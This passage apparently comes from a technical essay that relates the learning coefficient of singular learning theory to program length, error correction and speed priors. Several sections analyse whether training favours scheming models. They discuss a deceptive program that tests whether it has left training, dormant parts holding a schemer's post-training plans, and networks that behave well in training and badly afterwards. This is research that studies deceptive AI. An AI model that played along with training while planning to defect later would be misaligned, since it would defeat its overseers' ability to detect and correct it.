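The proof uses the fact that the probability a Bayesian learner assigns to a whole sequence of labels is the average, over the prior, of the probabilities that individual weight settings assign to it. Dropping the contributions of settings that don't match w\* can only lower this average. Each remaining setting assigns the sequence at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w\* does, and together these settings hold a share S of the prior. The learner's probability is therefore at least S·2^(−nε) times that of w\*, and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the bound.

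This argument holds wherever the inputs come from, because the matching weights agree with w\* on every input. The inputs may depend on one another, or change halfway from outdoor photographs to indoor ones. The bound also holds for any number of examples, while Watanabe's formulas describe what happens as n goes to infinity.

The drawback is a smaller region of weights. The learning coefficient uses the average divergence on training inputs, so a weight that doesn't affect the outputs on those inputs can take any value. Suppose a network gives label 1 a log-odds of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct value of both weights is zero, and x₂ is always zero in training. The average divergence is then proportional to w₁² near zero, so λ = 1/2. If x₂ can take other values later, a setting matches w\* only when both weights are within a distance of order ε from zero. The area of that region is proportional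 to ε², so C grows as 2 log₂(1/ε). Part of the increase from 1/2 to 2 comes from counting w₂. The rest comes from measuring the largest difference in log-probability, which is proportional to the error in a weight, while the average divergence is proportional to the square of that error.

Bushnaq asks whether C generally grows as λ′ log₂(1/ε) for some number λ′, and whether researchers could estimate λ′ with the sampling methods they use for λ. He expects C to be smaller than −log₂ V(ε), the corresponding quantity for the average loss, but the reverse seems to be true. If w\* gives the true probabilities, any setting that matches it to within ε on every input also has an average divergence of at most ε. The worst-case region therefore lies inside the average one, so C is at least as large. Ruling out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can shrink C.

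The main limitation for alignment is that this bound applies only to a learner that sees the correct label after every prediction and keeps updating. It limits the learner's total excess loss, but all 1,100 bits in the example above could come from the first inputs after a change in circumstances. The bound doesn't cover a deployed network whose weights no longer change, which might repeat the same mistake indefinitely. It therefore doesn't rule out a network that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards.

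### Two conjectures about networks and programs

The bound compares a network learner with weight settings of the same network. Bushnaq proposes two conjectures to relate networks to programs, one in each direction.

In the first, the total loss of a learner that uses programs exceeds that of any weight setting w\* by at most C(w\*, ε), plus the length of a program that simulates the architecture, plus error terms proportional to n. He thinks something like this is true, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network to a chosen numerical precision.

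Under the second conjecture, a learner that uses network weights predicts nearly as well as any program μ\* that a bounded machine can run. Its total loss exceeds that of μ\* by at most the length of μ\*, plus the number of bits needed to specify the machine within the network, plus nε. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with network weights would be much like switching between programming languages.

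He thinks the second is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and a uniform prior over polynomial coefficients is unlikely to resemble a prior over programs. The second might hold for architectures that can simulate a universal machine within limits on time and memory. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly to an internal state, can do this, and so can transformers, the architecture behind most language models, when they write out intermediate steps and read them back.

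Bushnaq at first expected that ability to be sufficient, but he couldn't prove the conjecture even for such transformers. He explains why in the comments under *From SLT to AIT*. Suppose the network stores a program with one neuron for each bit. A short program leaves some neurons unused, and a large negative bias can keep them switched off. Their other weights can then vary a good deal, but if they become too large they overcome the bias and the neurons interfere with the computation. The weights are therefore more constrained than unused bits on a program tape, which can take either value with no effect. As a result, his proofs multiply the program length by a factor greater than 1. He had not tried to prove the conjecture for recurrent networks.

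The factor matters because program length appears in an exponent. Ignoring the simulator's overhead, the conjecture would guarantee that a 1,000-bit program gets a share of about 2^(−1,000) of the weights. With a factor of 2, the guaranteed share is only 2^(−2,000).

### Does program length belong in the constant term?

Murfet's main objection to the February sketch concerned the role of program length, K, in the formulas. He argued in his comments on *Proof idea* that K's central role in Solomonoff induction is "an artifact of the use of a countable hypothesis class". When a Bayesian learner chooses among a countable set of hypotheses, its total excess loss is at most the logarithm of one over the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Solomonoff induction sets that prior to 2^(−K), so K appears in the bound. With continuous weights, the prior contributes only to the constant term, which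 λ log n eventually exceeds.

Bushnaq replied that a uniform prior over the weights is enough. In his construction, a few layers of a transformer simulate a universal machine and the other layers store the program. A shorter program leaves more weights free and so takes up more volume. The preference for short programs comes from the architecture. When μ generates the data, his provisional bound on the total excess loss was, in bits,

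bs + b(4.5 + 2.5r) K(μ) + O(1),

where b is the number of bits that the computer stores for each weight, s is the number of weights that the simulator needs, and r is the width of the vector that passes from layer to layer. With 16-bit weights and r = 1,000, each bit of program adds about 40,000 bits to the bound. Bushnaq blamed an inefficient way of storing the program and hoped to reduce the factor of 4.5 + 2.5r to 1, but he had no proof.

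Murfet asked where n was in this formula. Bushnaq answered that it doesn't appear if b is finite. For real-valued weights, he expected (log n)/2 to replace b, so that program length would be part of the leading term, where λ usually appears.

The two versions can be reconciled by considering how precisely the data determine a weight. When the loss rises quadratically, n examples determine a weight to about ½ log₂ n bits, as in the two-part code for regular models. The computer stores only b bits per weight, so a weight's description length stops growing when ½ log₂ n reaches b. With 16-bit weights spaced evenly over a range of about 1, and a loss equal to the square of the error, that happens after about 2³², or four billion, examples. It takes more examples for weights that influence the loss less, so some weights in a network may have reached the limit while others have not.

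Murfet was content to treat weights as continuous well below this limit, much as physicists use differential equations to describe sound in a solid made of atoms. He argued that if the set of weights is discrete, the ordinary bound for countable hypotheses applies for any prior. In that case, he said, the bound has no particular connection to program length unless someone adds one, and there is no learning coefficient. Bushnaq answers the point about program length with his construction, which connects a uniform prior to program length through the architecture.

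By the end, Murfet and Bushnaq nearly agreed on an inequality. Murfet thought it misleading to call λ "sort of" K, as the post had done, and suggested that the construction would show "something like λ≤K". Bushnaq accepted this, but said the bound needs an extra term for the weights that simulate the machine, and he expected a constant factor of at least 1/2 in front of K. The claim is then roughly λ ≤ aK + s′, where a and s′ depend on the architecture but not on the program. Murfet, Clift and Wallbridge had proved a similar inequality in 2021 for noisy versions of Turing machine codes.

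The result is only an inequality because a network may be able to compute a function with fewer precisely set weights than it needs to simulate a universal machine. It was less certain how close λ comes to program length at a weight setting that does store a program. Murfet expected λ to be lower when the stored program includes error correction. Bushnaq had been looking for a construction where this happens but didn't know whether it would work. He said the relation to λ was the part of his account he was least confident in.

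### Which description length λ matches

Suppose a network is only a lookup table, with 1,000 equally likely inputs and a separate weight that gives the output for each. If the correct outputs are the first 1,000 digits of π, every weight has to be right and the loss is quadratic in all of them, so λ = 500. If the correct outputs are random digits, λ is still 500. The Kolmogorov complexities of the two cases are very different, because a short program computes the digits of π, while 1,000 random digits take about 3,300 bits. The lookup table can't run the program for π, so the regularity in the digits doesn't reduce the number of weights that have to be set.

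The learning coefficient can also understate description length. Suppose a network has a single weight, whose correct value is a number with 1,000 random binary digits, and the loss is the squared error. Then λ = 1/2, as it would be if the correct value were zero. As the sample size n grows, the data determine more of the digits, at a rate of half a bit for each doubling of n. λ measures only this rate, which is the same for every correct value.

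The theorem of Urdshals and colleagues therefore ties λ to a particular kind of description length. The architecture and the prior over weights fix the encoding, and the amount of data determines how precisely the encoding has to specify a hypothesis. Of the meanings of simplicity that Carlsmith distinguishes, this is closest to parameter simplicity. Hubinger's argument relies instead on the length of the written-out program code, which λ can track only in a network that can store and run such code. Bushnaq suggested in *Proof idea* that, for networks that process an input in a single pass, λ is closer to circuit complexity, the number of elementary operations in a computation without loops.

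In some networks, the length of a function's shortest program has an exact counterpart in the weights, though it is a different quantity from the learning coefficient. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer in a loop and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. He asks how small the weights can be if the network must compute a given function f but can be any size. If every nonzero weight equals δ or −δ, his measure of total weight size is the number of nonzero weights. As K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, grows, the ratio of the smallest possible total to K(f)/log₂ K(f) approaches 1. The logarithm appears because the position of a nonzero weight also carries information. For a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights.

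This could matter for real training, because developers commonly use weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. Musat shows that with the right penalty strength, the best possible solution (the global optimum) compresses the data about as well as the most probable program under the universal prior. He does not claim this for other solutions. His preliminary investigations suggest that the full posterior under common priors, such as a Gaussian, is unlikely to match the posterior over programs.

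Zero weights may be part of the reason. They add nothing to Musat's total, but a weight that has to stay near zero to avoid disturbing the computation restricts the volume of good settings and adds to λ, just as a weight that has to stay near 1 does. Bushnaq encountered a similar difficulty with unused neurons.

An upper bound on λ in terms of description length does not show that the posterior favours goals with shorter programs. Suppose one goal has a 300-bit program and another a 350-bit program, and that λ ≤ K holds with no extra constants. The first goal could have λ = 200 and the second λ = 40, since both values satisfy the bound. At equal loss, the posterior would then favour the second goal, despite its longer program, by a factor that grows as n¹⁶⁰.

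## What unused, duplicated and error-corrected parts cost

Program length gives only an upper bound on the learning coefficient λ, so two programs of the same length can have different values of λ. Working out when they differ requires a model in which programs are points in a continuous space. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) builds such a model from Turing machine codes whose symbols are sometimes misread.

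### Programs with reading errors

A Turing machine works on a tape of symbols and is always in one of finitely many states. Its code is a list of rules, one for each pair of a symbol and a state. Each rule has three entries: the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, move right or stay. A universal machine runs any such code by looking up the rule for the current symbol and state at each step.

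Clift and colleagues replace every entry with a probability distribution over the values it could have. Each time the universal machine looks up an entry, it draws a new value from that distribution. An ordinary program is the special case in which every entry has its intended value with probability 1. The probabilities of the wrong values serve as the weights. With N symbols and M states there are NM rules, and each rule has N + M of these probabilities.

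The learner gets inputs, each paired with the correct final state after a fixed number of steps, and forms a posterior over noisy codes. A program that always gives the right answer has the lowest possible loss, and its learning coefficient depends on how much misreading it tolerates.

Suppose the smallest program that solves the task uses R rules. Clift and colleagues proved that

λ ≤ ½ (N + M) R.

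Each rule in use has N + M error probabilities, each of which adds at most 1/2 to λ, and unused rules add nothing. This upper bound is proportional to program length, but according to the paper, λ also depends on how the program uses each symbol.

### The cost of one symbol

Murfet worked out one such effect in a March 2024 forum post, *Simple versus short*. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) treats it more fully.

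Suppose one entry has a single possible wrong value, r is the chance of misreading it each time, and all the other entries are free of errors. If the program never uses this entry, the loss doesn't depend on r, so the entry adds nothing to λ.

Suppose instead that the program uses the entry but still gives the right output when up to s readings go wrong. A wrong output then requires at least s + 1 misreadings. If the universal machine reads the entry k times, there are finitely many ways to choose s + 1 of those readings, so the chance of a wrong output is at most a constant times r^(s+1).

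In Murfet and Troiani's model, the divergence is proportional to the square of that chance when the chance is small. The excess loss is therefore at most a constant times r^(2(s+1)). It stays within a tolerance ε whenever r is below a constant times ε^(1/(2(s+1))), and this exponent bounds the learning coefficient:

λ ≤ 1 / (2(s + 1)).

An unprotected entry adds at most 1/2 to the learning coefficient. If the program tolerates one misreading of the entry, the maximum falls to 1/4, and if it tolerates two, the maximum is 1/6.

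The 2024 post has the weaker bound 1/(s + 2), which gives 1/3 for an entry that tolerates one misreading. Its proof expands the squared error in powers of r and shows that all terms up to r^(s+1) vanish. But the error itself has no terms below r^(s+1), so its square has none below r^(2s+2). Murfet and Troiani use this in a more general result. If only d kinds of error can occur, and a program corrects any combination of up to C errors, then λ is at most d/(2(C + 1)). With d = 1 and C = s, this is the stronger bound above, 1/(2(s + 1)).

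The square comes from Murfet and Troiani's assumption that a coin flip occasionally replaces the label. The best prediction then already allows for some wrong labels, so a small extra chance e of a wrong output changes the divergence only at second order. If the labels were always right, the same program would have an excess loss of −log(1 − e), which is about e. The loss would then be linear in e, and every contribution to the learning coefficient derived here for noisy codes would double.

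They allow this label noise to be so rare that no experiment is likely to reveal it. But the square law applies only when e is well below the noise rate, and the posterior concentrates on such codes only after the sample includes many wrong labels. For smaller samples, the doubled costs are a better guide. Since all of them double, the ranking of the arrangements stays the same.

### Duplicates and majority votes

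Quanta Magazine (2021) describes a simple error-correcting code in which the sender sends each bit three times. The message 01 becomes 000111, and if noise turns that into 010110, the receiver recovers 01 by taking the majority bit in each group of three. Networks and programs can also contain duplicates, but the effect on λ depends on how the duplicates are used.

Suppose a network computes (w₁ + w₂)x and the correct output is 3x. The loss is proportional to (w₁ + w₂ − 3)², so the low-loss settings form a strip along the line w₁ + w₂ = 3. λ is 1/2, the same as with a single weight, because the data determine only the sum of the two weights.

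Next, suppose a program reads one stored symbol three times and takes a majority vote. The output is wrong if at least two readings are wrong, which has probability 3r² − 2r³. The loss grows as r⁴, so λ = 1/4. To keep the chance of a wrong output below 0.001, an unprotected symbol needs r below 0.001, whereas this one only needs r below about 0.018. The range of acceptable values is about 18 times larger, which is worth 4.2 bits. (A squared error of 0.001² is one in a million, so this is roughly the precision that a million examples would demand. The λ log n term alone would put the advantage at 5 bits.)

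This saving depends on the errors in the readings being independent. An ordinary network weight that is slightly wrong is wrong by the same amount every time the network uses it, so reading it three times and taking a majority vote doesn't reduce the error. The result for repeated readings therefore doesn't apply directly to networks.

If the program instead stores three copies of the symbol and reads each one once, the copies have separate error probabilities r₁, r₂ and r₃. The chance that a majority is wrong is about r₁r₂ + r₁r₃ + r₂r₃, and the loss is proportional to its square. For the loss to be at most ε, it is enough that all three probabilities are below about ε^(1/4). That region has a volume proportional to ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4. (One copy can be much less reliable if the other two are more reliable, but this doesn't add enough volume to change the exponent.)

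Three copies with a majority vote therefore add more to λ than one unprotected symbol, though less than the 3/2 added by three symbols that must all be correct. Adding more copies raises λ further. For odd k, k stored copies add k/(k + 1) in total, while k readings of one symbol add 1/(k + 1). Redundancy can lower λ, leave it unchanged or raise it.

*Simple versus short* points out that a program can protect all its symbols at once by running several times and taking a majority vote, though this takes longer. If any misreading spoils a run, an unprotected program with 1,000 entries, each with one possible wrong value, has λ = 500. If the program runs three times and votes, a wrong answer requires at least two spoiled runs, and λ falls to 250.

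The vote needs its own code. Suppose this code adds 400 unprotected entries, which add another 200 to λ. The longer program then has 1,400 entries and λ = 450, compared with 1,000 entries and λ = 500 for the original. At a million examples, a difference of 50 in λ comes to about 1,000 bits, so the λ log n term strongly favours the longer program. A prior that halves the probability for every extra bit of code would favour the shorter one.

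It is unclear how often such a scheme lowers λ. If the vote needed 600 unprotected entries, it would raise λ to 550. Murfet and Troiani also note that a misreading in the last change of state can flip the answer, with no later step to correct it. Their theorem covers only models in which errors are confined to a chosen set of entries, and they don't use it to make claims about λ when any entry can go wrong.

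### A small machine worked by hand

Both papers use a task called detectA, in which the machine should accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. A natural program for this starts in a "reject" state and moves right past any Bs. When it reaches an A, it switches to "accept" and stays there. The program has six rules, one for each combination of three symbols (including the blank) and two states, and so 30 possible kinds of misreading.

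Murfet and Troiani ran this program for two steps on six strings of one or two letters and checked which single misreadings could change the answer. Only six of the 30 kinds could. Some of the other 24 are in rules that the program never reaches on these strings. Others are in rules it does use, but are harmless. For example, it doesn't matter what the program writes over the A it has just found, because it has already accepted.

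But the 24 kinds of misreading still add something to λ, because two that are harmless alone can together cause an error. On the input A, the program might write a B over the A, then misread the rule for a B in the accept state and reject. Because an error takes two misreadings, the 24 kinds add at most 24/4 = 6 to λ, instead of 12.

The six critical kinds add 1/2 each to λ. Some have similar effects, and Murfet and Troiani find two directions in which errors in one entry would offset errors in another, as with the two weights that add up to 3. The loss has no curvature in these directions, but moving along them would require a negative error probability. Adding up these contributions puts λ for this program between 3 and 9, compared with 15 for a regular model with 30 weights.

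Clift and colleagues had estimated λ for the whole space of noisy codes by sampling from the posterior, using longer strings with maximum lengths of seven to ten letters. Their estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, with standard deviations between 1 and 3.5. They describe the estimates as rough, but all are well below 15. They also found a 14-dimensional family of exact solutions, which shows that λ is at most (30 − 14)/2 = 8.

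The program entry that switches the state to "accept" when the program finds an A illustrates how demanding error correction is. On the input A, a single misreading does no harm, because the head is still over the A at the next step and the program can switch to "accept" then. On the input BA, the program reaches the A only in its last step, so a single misreading can make it reject. One such input is enough to make the entry contribute the full 1/2.

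### Structural Bayesianism

Murfet and Troiani conclude that, in general, the posterior favours programs that "not only predict *well* but predict *properly*", which they call structural Bayesianism. The posterior can give one algorithm more probability than another even when both make the same predictions, because their internal structures respond differently to small changes.

Branching affects the loss in this way too, as error correction does. If a program sorts its inputs into two groups and uses separate rules for each, a misreading in one set of rules never affects inputs from the other group. The matrix of second derivatives therefore has a block of zeros in the entries that pair rules from different sets. The single number λ can't represent this pattern, so the shape of the loss contains more information about an algorithm than λ does.

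The evidence for this view consists of theorems about one model and a few examples worked by hand. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that there is no general definition of a program's internal structure to compare with the geometry. They also compared two programs for detectA, but only at the entry that switches to "accept" on finding an A. The learning coefficient for that entry was the same in both programs, which doesn't show whether their full learning coefficients differ.

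The results also depend on the choice of universal machine. One could build a machine that recognises part of a program and uses a lookup table to jump straight to its result, so that the structure of that part has no effect on the loss. For Kolmogorov complexity, the invariance theorem limits the effect of such choices. Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable theorem for the geometry, and say it is unclear what one could hope to prove.

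### Parts that training never uses

A dormant part of a network or program, one that never affects the output on training inputs, adds nothing to λ. Its contents may still matter a great deal for alignment, for instance if they include a scheming model's plans for after training.

The data provide no information about a dormant part. If the prior treats the part as independent of everything else, its posterior is the same as its prior, however many examples there are. A setting of the part that takes up a share S of the prior therefore adds −log₂ S bits to the constant term of the free energy.

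In the noisy codes for detectA, for example, a rule that no training input reaches has three entries: the symbol to write, the direction of movement and the next state. Suppose each entry must take a specified value at least 90% of the time. Under a uniform prior, 1% of the distributions over the three possible symbols meet this condition, as do 1% of those over the three directions and 10% of those over the two possible next states. Together, that is one part in 100,000, or about 17 bits, regardless of the number of training examples.

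A difference in λ eventually outweighs this penalty, as it would any fixed penalty. Suppose solution A has a λ lower by 1 than solution B's, but also needs a dormant part that takes 20 bits to specify. Ignoring multiplicities and other constants, A's lower λ gives it an advantage of log₂ n bits after n examples, which offsets the 20-bit penalty at about a million examples.

If the specification took 200 bits, A would catch up only at 2²⁰⁰ examples, far more than any training set will contain. So λ alone can be badly misleading about solutions with a lot of dormant content. Description length does better because it counts those bits in full. Murfet and Troiani expect that lower-order terms may matter particularly for learning programs, and they regard the learning coefficient as a starting point for the theory.

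The number of bits depends on how specific the dormant part has to be. Every network does something on unfamiliar inputs, and many settings may lead to the same general kind of behaviour. If one setting in eight does, specifying that kind of behaviour takes only three bits, even though specifying an exact setting may take hundreds. An argument about dormant goals therefore needs an estimate of the total share of settings that would be dangerous.

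### Backup heads in transformers

Transformers contain components called attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. When researchers switch off one head, other heads, called backup heads, sometimes take over part of its job, which is known as self-repair. *Simple versus short* suggests backup heads as a possible example of training favoring error correction, but says that nobody knows whether training does favor it.

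Murfet and Troiani don't claim to have settled this either. They mention earlier work that relates a network's sensitivity to errors during its computation to how well it generalises, and a suggestion that evolution in noisy conditions tends to produce error-correcting codes. Both are consistent with the idea that gradient descent selects networks for their backups, but neither shows that it does.

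The results above suggest that a low λ is at best a weak reason to expect backup heads. A backup head has its own weights, so it is more like a stored copy than a second reading. In the simplest case, the main head has one relevant weight that is off by a, and the backup has one that is off by b. If the output goes wrong only when both are off, the error is proportional to ab and the loss to a²b², which is the cross from the earlier table. Without the backup, the loss is proportional to a². λ is 1/2 in both cases, but the multiplicity m is 2 with the backup and 1 without it.

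So even a perfect backup only raises the multiplicity here and doesn't lower λ. At a million examples, this saves log log n, or about 3.8 bits. If switching to the backup needs even one extra weight, which usually adds 1/2 to λ, that adds about 10 bits and more than cancels the saving.

Backup heads may also have other causes. Some developers train with dropout, which disables random parts of the network, so backups directly lower the training loss. To show that training favors error correction apart from its effect on the loss, an experiment would have to compare solutions that fit equally well, some with error correction and some without, and check which kind training reaches more often. Neither the 2024 post nor Murfet and Troiani report such an experiment.

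The post also speculates about agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for their actions. A policy that takes effective control of its environment might be able to correct its mistakes as it goes, so its individual actions would need less precision and the policy could be simpler. If so, a preference for low λ might favour goal-directed behaviour. The post leaves this as an open question and gives no calculation.

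## Whether running time carries a price

Running a program three times and taking a majority vote can give a lower learning coefficient than running it once, but it takes about three times as long. Kolmogorov complexity does not include running time. Two programs of the same length get the same weight under the universal prior, even if one halts within a second and the other after a million years.

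### Levin's complexity and speed priors

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write it as

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) },

where the minimum is over all programs p that output x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes. Doubling the running time costs one bit, as much as making the program one bit longer. A million steps cost about 20 bits.

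Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this idea into the first speed prior in 2002. He started from a search procedure that works in phases. In phase i, every program p of at most i bits may run for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so shorter programs get more time. Each program that outputs x in phase i adds 2^(−i−|p|) to the weight of x. Filan and colleagues show that a program with running time t contributes 2^(−2|p|)/t in total, up to a constant factor. Their own variant uses 2^(−|p|)/t, which corresponds directly to Levin's measure. Doubling the running time halves a program's weight under both priors, but an extra bit of length divides it by four under Schmidhuber's and by two under theirs.

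These penalties are mild enough to allow good prediction. If a program can compute a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor based on the variant makes at most on the order of log n errors in the first n symbols. The logarithm comes from the time penalty. A program that takes n² steps to print n symbols has weight 2^(−|p|)/n², as if it were 2 log₂ n bits longer.

### The speed argument about deceptive models

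A model whose goal is the one its developers intended can start on its task at once. A schemer first has to work out that doing well in training serves its own goal, and then keep checking whether it is time to stop cooperating. These steps take computation, so a training process that penalised computation would disfavour schemers. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) looks for priors that penalise computation because simple programs, though they tend to generalise well, may be more likely to be deceptive.

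The most detailed defence is *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), which compares three programs. An honest program stores a stand-in for the intended goal and pursues it directly. A "simple deceptive" program stores only the simplest possible goal, so in every episode it must work out again that it should pass training and what training rewards. A "fast deceptive" program stores both goals and a test for whether it has left training, such as whether anyone has factored a particular very large number. This last program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so simplicity and speed both favour the honest program over it.

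The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so the comparison depends on how many bits of length a given delay counts as. The post's author expects the extra length from storing a fact to count for less than the extra time from rediscovering it, because a search has to try several wrong candidates first, but calls this a vague intuition.

Hubinger is more sceptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. He argues that a very strong speed penalty favours lookup tables that memorise the training answers, so developers would have to mix in some preference for simplicity, which may favour the deceptive model again. A model with memory could also work out once that it should do well in training, store the conclusion, and afterwards spend time only on looking it up. Finally, a model might search internally for algorithms, and a fast search will tend to find simple ones, regardless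 of the prior used to select the model. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* repeats this last objection.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* concedes that memory lasting from one episode to the next could remove the speed penalty, since a thought computed once can be used in many episodes. Carlsmith replies that a stored conclusion may take up the same sort of space as a goal, so caching could save time but add complexity. Training might even entrench the conclusion "do well in training" and remove the goal that led to it.

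Carlsmith also puts numbers on the comparison. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence per input. If deciding to play along with training takes ten of them, a schemer uses about 0.1% of its computation on this. By his estimate, a simpler goal saves at most about 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, and he sees no reason to expect the smaller saving to win. (He thinks checking for opportunities to escape could take considerably more reasoning, especially under close monitoring, but that all these differences could easily be lost in the noise.)

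Levin's measure reverses Carlsmith's conclusion. Taking 0.1% more steps adds log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits, while the simpler goal in Carlsmith's other example removes up to 50 bits. A schemer would have to run 2⁵⁰ times as long to cancel the full 50 bits. The speed argument therefore needs a much steeper penalty than Levin's logarithm, and Hubinger's worry about lookup tables applies to steep penalties.

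### No term for time in the free energy

The free energy depends on the weights only through the training loss ℓₙ(w) and the prior φ(w). If two weight settings make the same predictions and have the same prior density, they contribute equally, even if one takes a thousand times as many steps to run. Dividing φ(w) by the running time would penalize slower computations. Like other fixed changes to the prior, this would affect only the constant term, and a difference in λ would outweigh it given enough examples.

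The majority-vote scheme from *Simple versus short* lowers what a symbol in a noisy program adds to λ from 1/2 to 1/4. Levin's measure adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, for the three runs. With a million examples, the lower λ reduces the free energy by ¼ log₂ n, or about 5 bits. Even with this logarithmic penalty for time, the slower program's free energy is about 3.4 bits lower. The penalty and the reduction are equal at n = 81, although with so few examples the constant terms matter too.

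This calculation leaves out the code for the vote. A single unprotected symbol in that code would add about 10 bits, so voting to protect just one symbol isn't worthwhile. But the penalty for time applies once to the whole program, while the vote saves bits on every symbol it protects. In the earlier example with 1,000 entries and 400 more for the vote, λ falls from 500 to 450, which saves about 1,000 bits. Tripling the running time still adds only 1.6 bits. Levin's measure would favour the shorter program here, but almost entirely because of the 400 extra entries.

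### How time can enter indirectly

A standard feedforward network does the same arithmetic on every input, whatever its weights. Training therefore doesn't choose between faster and slower solutions, though the network's depth limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. This complicates one of Hubinger's arguments against speed priors. He cites experiments on double descent, in which networks just large enough to fit their training data generalise worst, and treats small networks as fast ones. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objected that these experiments vary network width, and that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed.

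The limit on steps matters only when the task needs all of them. If a schemer's ten extra steps run in parallel with other work, or the network has layers to spare, they don't raise the loss. If they displace useful work, the loss rises, and the free energy includes that increase multiplied by n, the number of examples. With a million examples, an increase of 0.0001 per example adds 100 to the free energy, or about 144 bits. Extra steps in a fixed-depth network can therefore carry no penalty, or a much larger one than under Levin's measure.

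Time can also affect λ, if extra steps need extra weights. Suppose a calculation repeats one step 100 times, and each repetition depends on 20 weights. If a feedforward network uses a separate layer for each repetition, and the data determine all 2,000 weights separately, λ is 1,000. A recurrent network that applies one layer 100 times has only 20 weights to set, so its λ is 10. Both networks carry out the same 100 steps. (Depth alone does not raise λ. If each of 100 layers just multiplies its input by a single weight and the correct output is 3x, only the product of the weights matters, and λ is 1/2.)

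Reusing a weight may still add to measured complexity, because small errors can build up. Suppose a network multiplies its input k times by the same weight w, and the correct output equals the input. Near w = 1, the loss is proportional to k²(w − 1)². λ is 1/2 for every k, but the range of acceptable weights shrinks as 1/k, which adds log₂ k bits to the constant term.

Levin's measure adds the same amount for k steps, but here it is added for each reused weight. If errors in 20 weights build up in this way over 1,000 repetitions, the total is about 200 bits, as much as those weights contribute through λ log n at a million examples. The total would be much higher if every step doubled the existing error, since the acceptable range would then shrink by about half with each repetition. If the steps damped errors, the total would level off.

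A language model similarly reuses its weights when it writes out a chain of thought, because it applies the same network to produce every token. It can therefore reason for longer without new weights.

Developers can discourage long running times by subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers speed priors of this form, as penalties added to the loss. Two policies that give the same answers at different lengths then have different losses. Suppose the penalty is 0.00001 per token and one policy uses 100 extra tokens per episode. If the reward enters the free energy as a negative loss, the extra tokens add 1,000 to the free energy over a million episodes. The slower policy would need a λ about 72 lower to offset this.

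*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests a different method, in which training starts with very few passes through the network per action and allows more only if performance is poor. This is meant to let an honest program do well before a slower deceptive program has enough time to. The method limits running time but does not penalize solutions within the limit for the steps they use.

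### Circuit size and program length

Circuits, unlike programs, have no loops. Suppose one step of a calculation takes 50 gates, or elementary operations, and has to run 1,000 times. A circuit that repeats the step in full each time needs 50,000 gates, while a program needs only one description of the step and about ten bits for the number 1,000.

In *Proof idea*, Bushnaq likened λ to circuit complexity only for feedforward networks. For a recurrent network, or a transformer that reads its own output back in, he likened it to program length, with the number of passes through the network setting the maximum running time. The measures respond very differently when a calculation repeats a step twice as many times:

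| Measure | Effect of doubling the repetitions |
|---|---|
| Program length | about one more bit, to state the number |
| Levin's complexity | about one more bit for the number and one for time |
| Size of a circuit that copies the step | roughly doubles |
| λ with separate weights for each repetition | at most roughly doubles |
| λ with the same weights throughout | need not change, though the constant term may rise |

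Hubinger counts circuit size among the speed priors. He found it attractive because the number of gates is already a kind of description length, so there is no need to choose separately how to balance speed against simplicity. When he wrote the post, he didn't know whether the resulting balance would rule out deceptive models, and he later came to think that it would not. The commenter who raised the point about width found it odd to call circuit size a speed prior, and thought that priors over programs give poor intuitions about neural networks. This commenter thought the most important factor is how likely a circuit is under the random distribution from which training starts.

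Even in a single pass, λ does not match circuit size exactly. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text. If it carries out a step at 1,000 positions, the corresponding circuit contains 1,000 copies of that step, but the weights contribute to λ only once.

The free energy formula has no term for computation at inference time, but in a given architecture λ may still depend on how much computation a solution does. Carlsmith suggests that a schemer's extra reasoning might need weights of its own, and in a single-pass network those weights could raise λ. A model that reasons over many passes may instead be able to use the general reasoning ability it already needs for its tasks. Its scheming would then take time but add little to λ. In that case, the free energy gives little support to the speed argument unless training penalizes long reasoning or the extra reasoning worsens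 the model's answers.

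## How the measure depends on architecture and data

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, while the learning coefficient λ depends on the network's architecture, the data and, in some cases, the prior over weights. The theorems that limit these two kinds of dependence are very different, although people who defend λ sometimes treat the two kinds as the same.

### Changing the machine or the coordinates

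By the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine shifts Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. The comparable theorem for λ applies only to a single model written in different coordinates. It guarantees that λ stays the same if the change of coordinates is smooth and has a smooth inverse.

Lau and colleagues point out that rescaling a network's weights doesn't affect λ, although it can badly distort complexity measures based on second derivatives. Suppose a network computes w₁w₂x and the correct output is x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function. The second derivatives of the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² with respect to the two weights add up to 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second, while λ is 1/2 at both.

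### The same functions with different exponents

The models f = wx and f = w³x each have one weight, w. They can compute the same functions, and each function has exactly one weight setting in each model. If the correct output is always zero and the loss is squared error, the loss is proportional to w² in the first model and to w⁶ in the second, so λ is 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second.

The change from w to w³ is invertible, but its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero, so the invariance theorem doesn't apply there. If the correct output is x instead, the best weight is 1 in both models. The second model's loss is close to 9(w − 1)² near that point, and λ is 1/2 in both.

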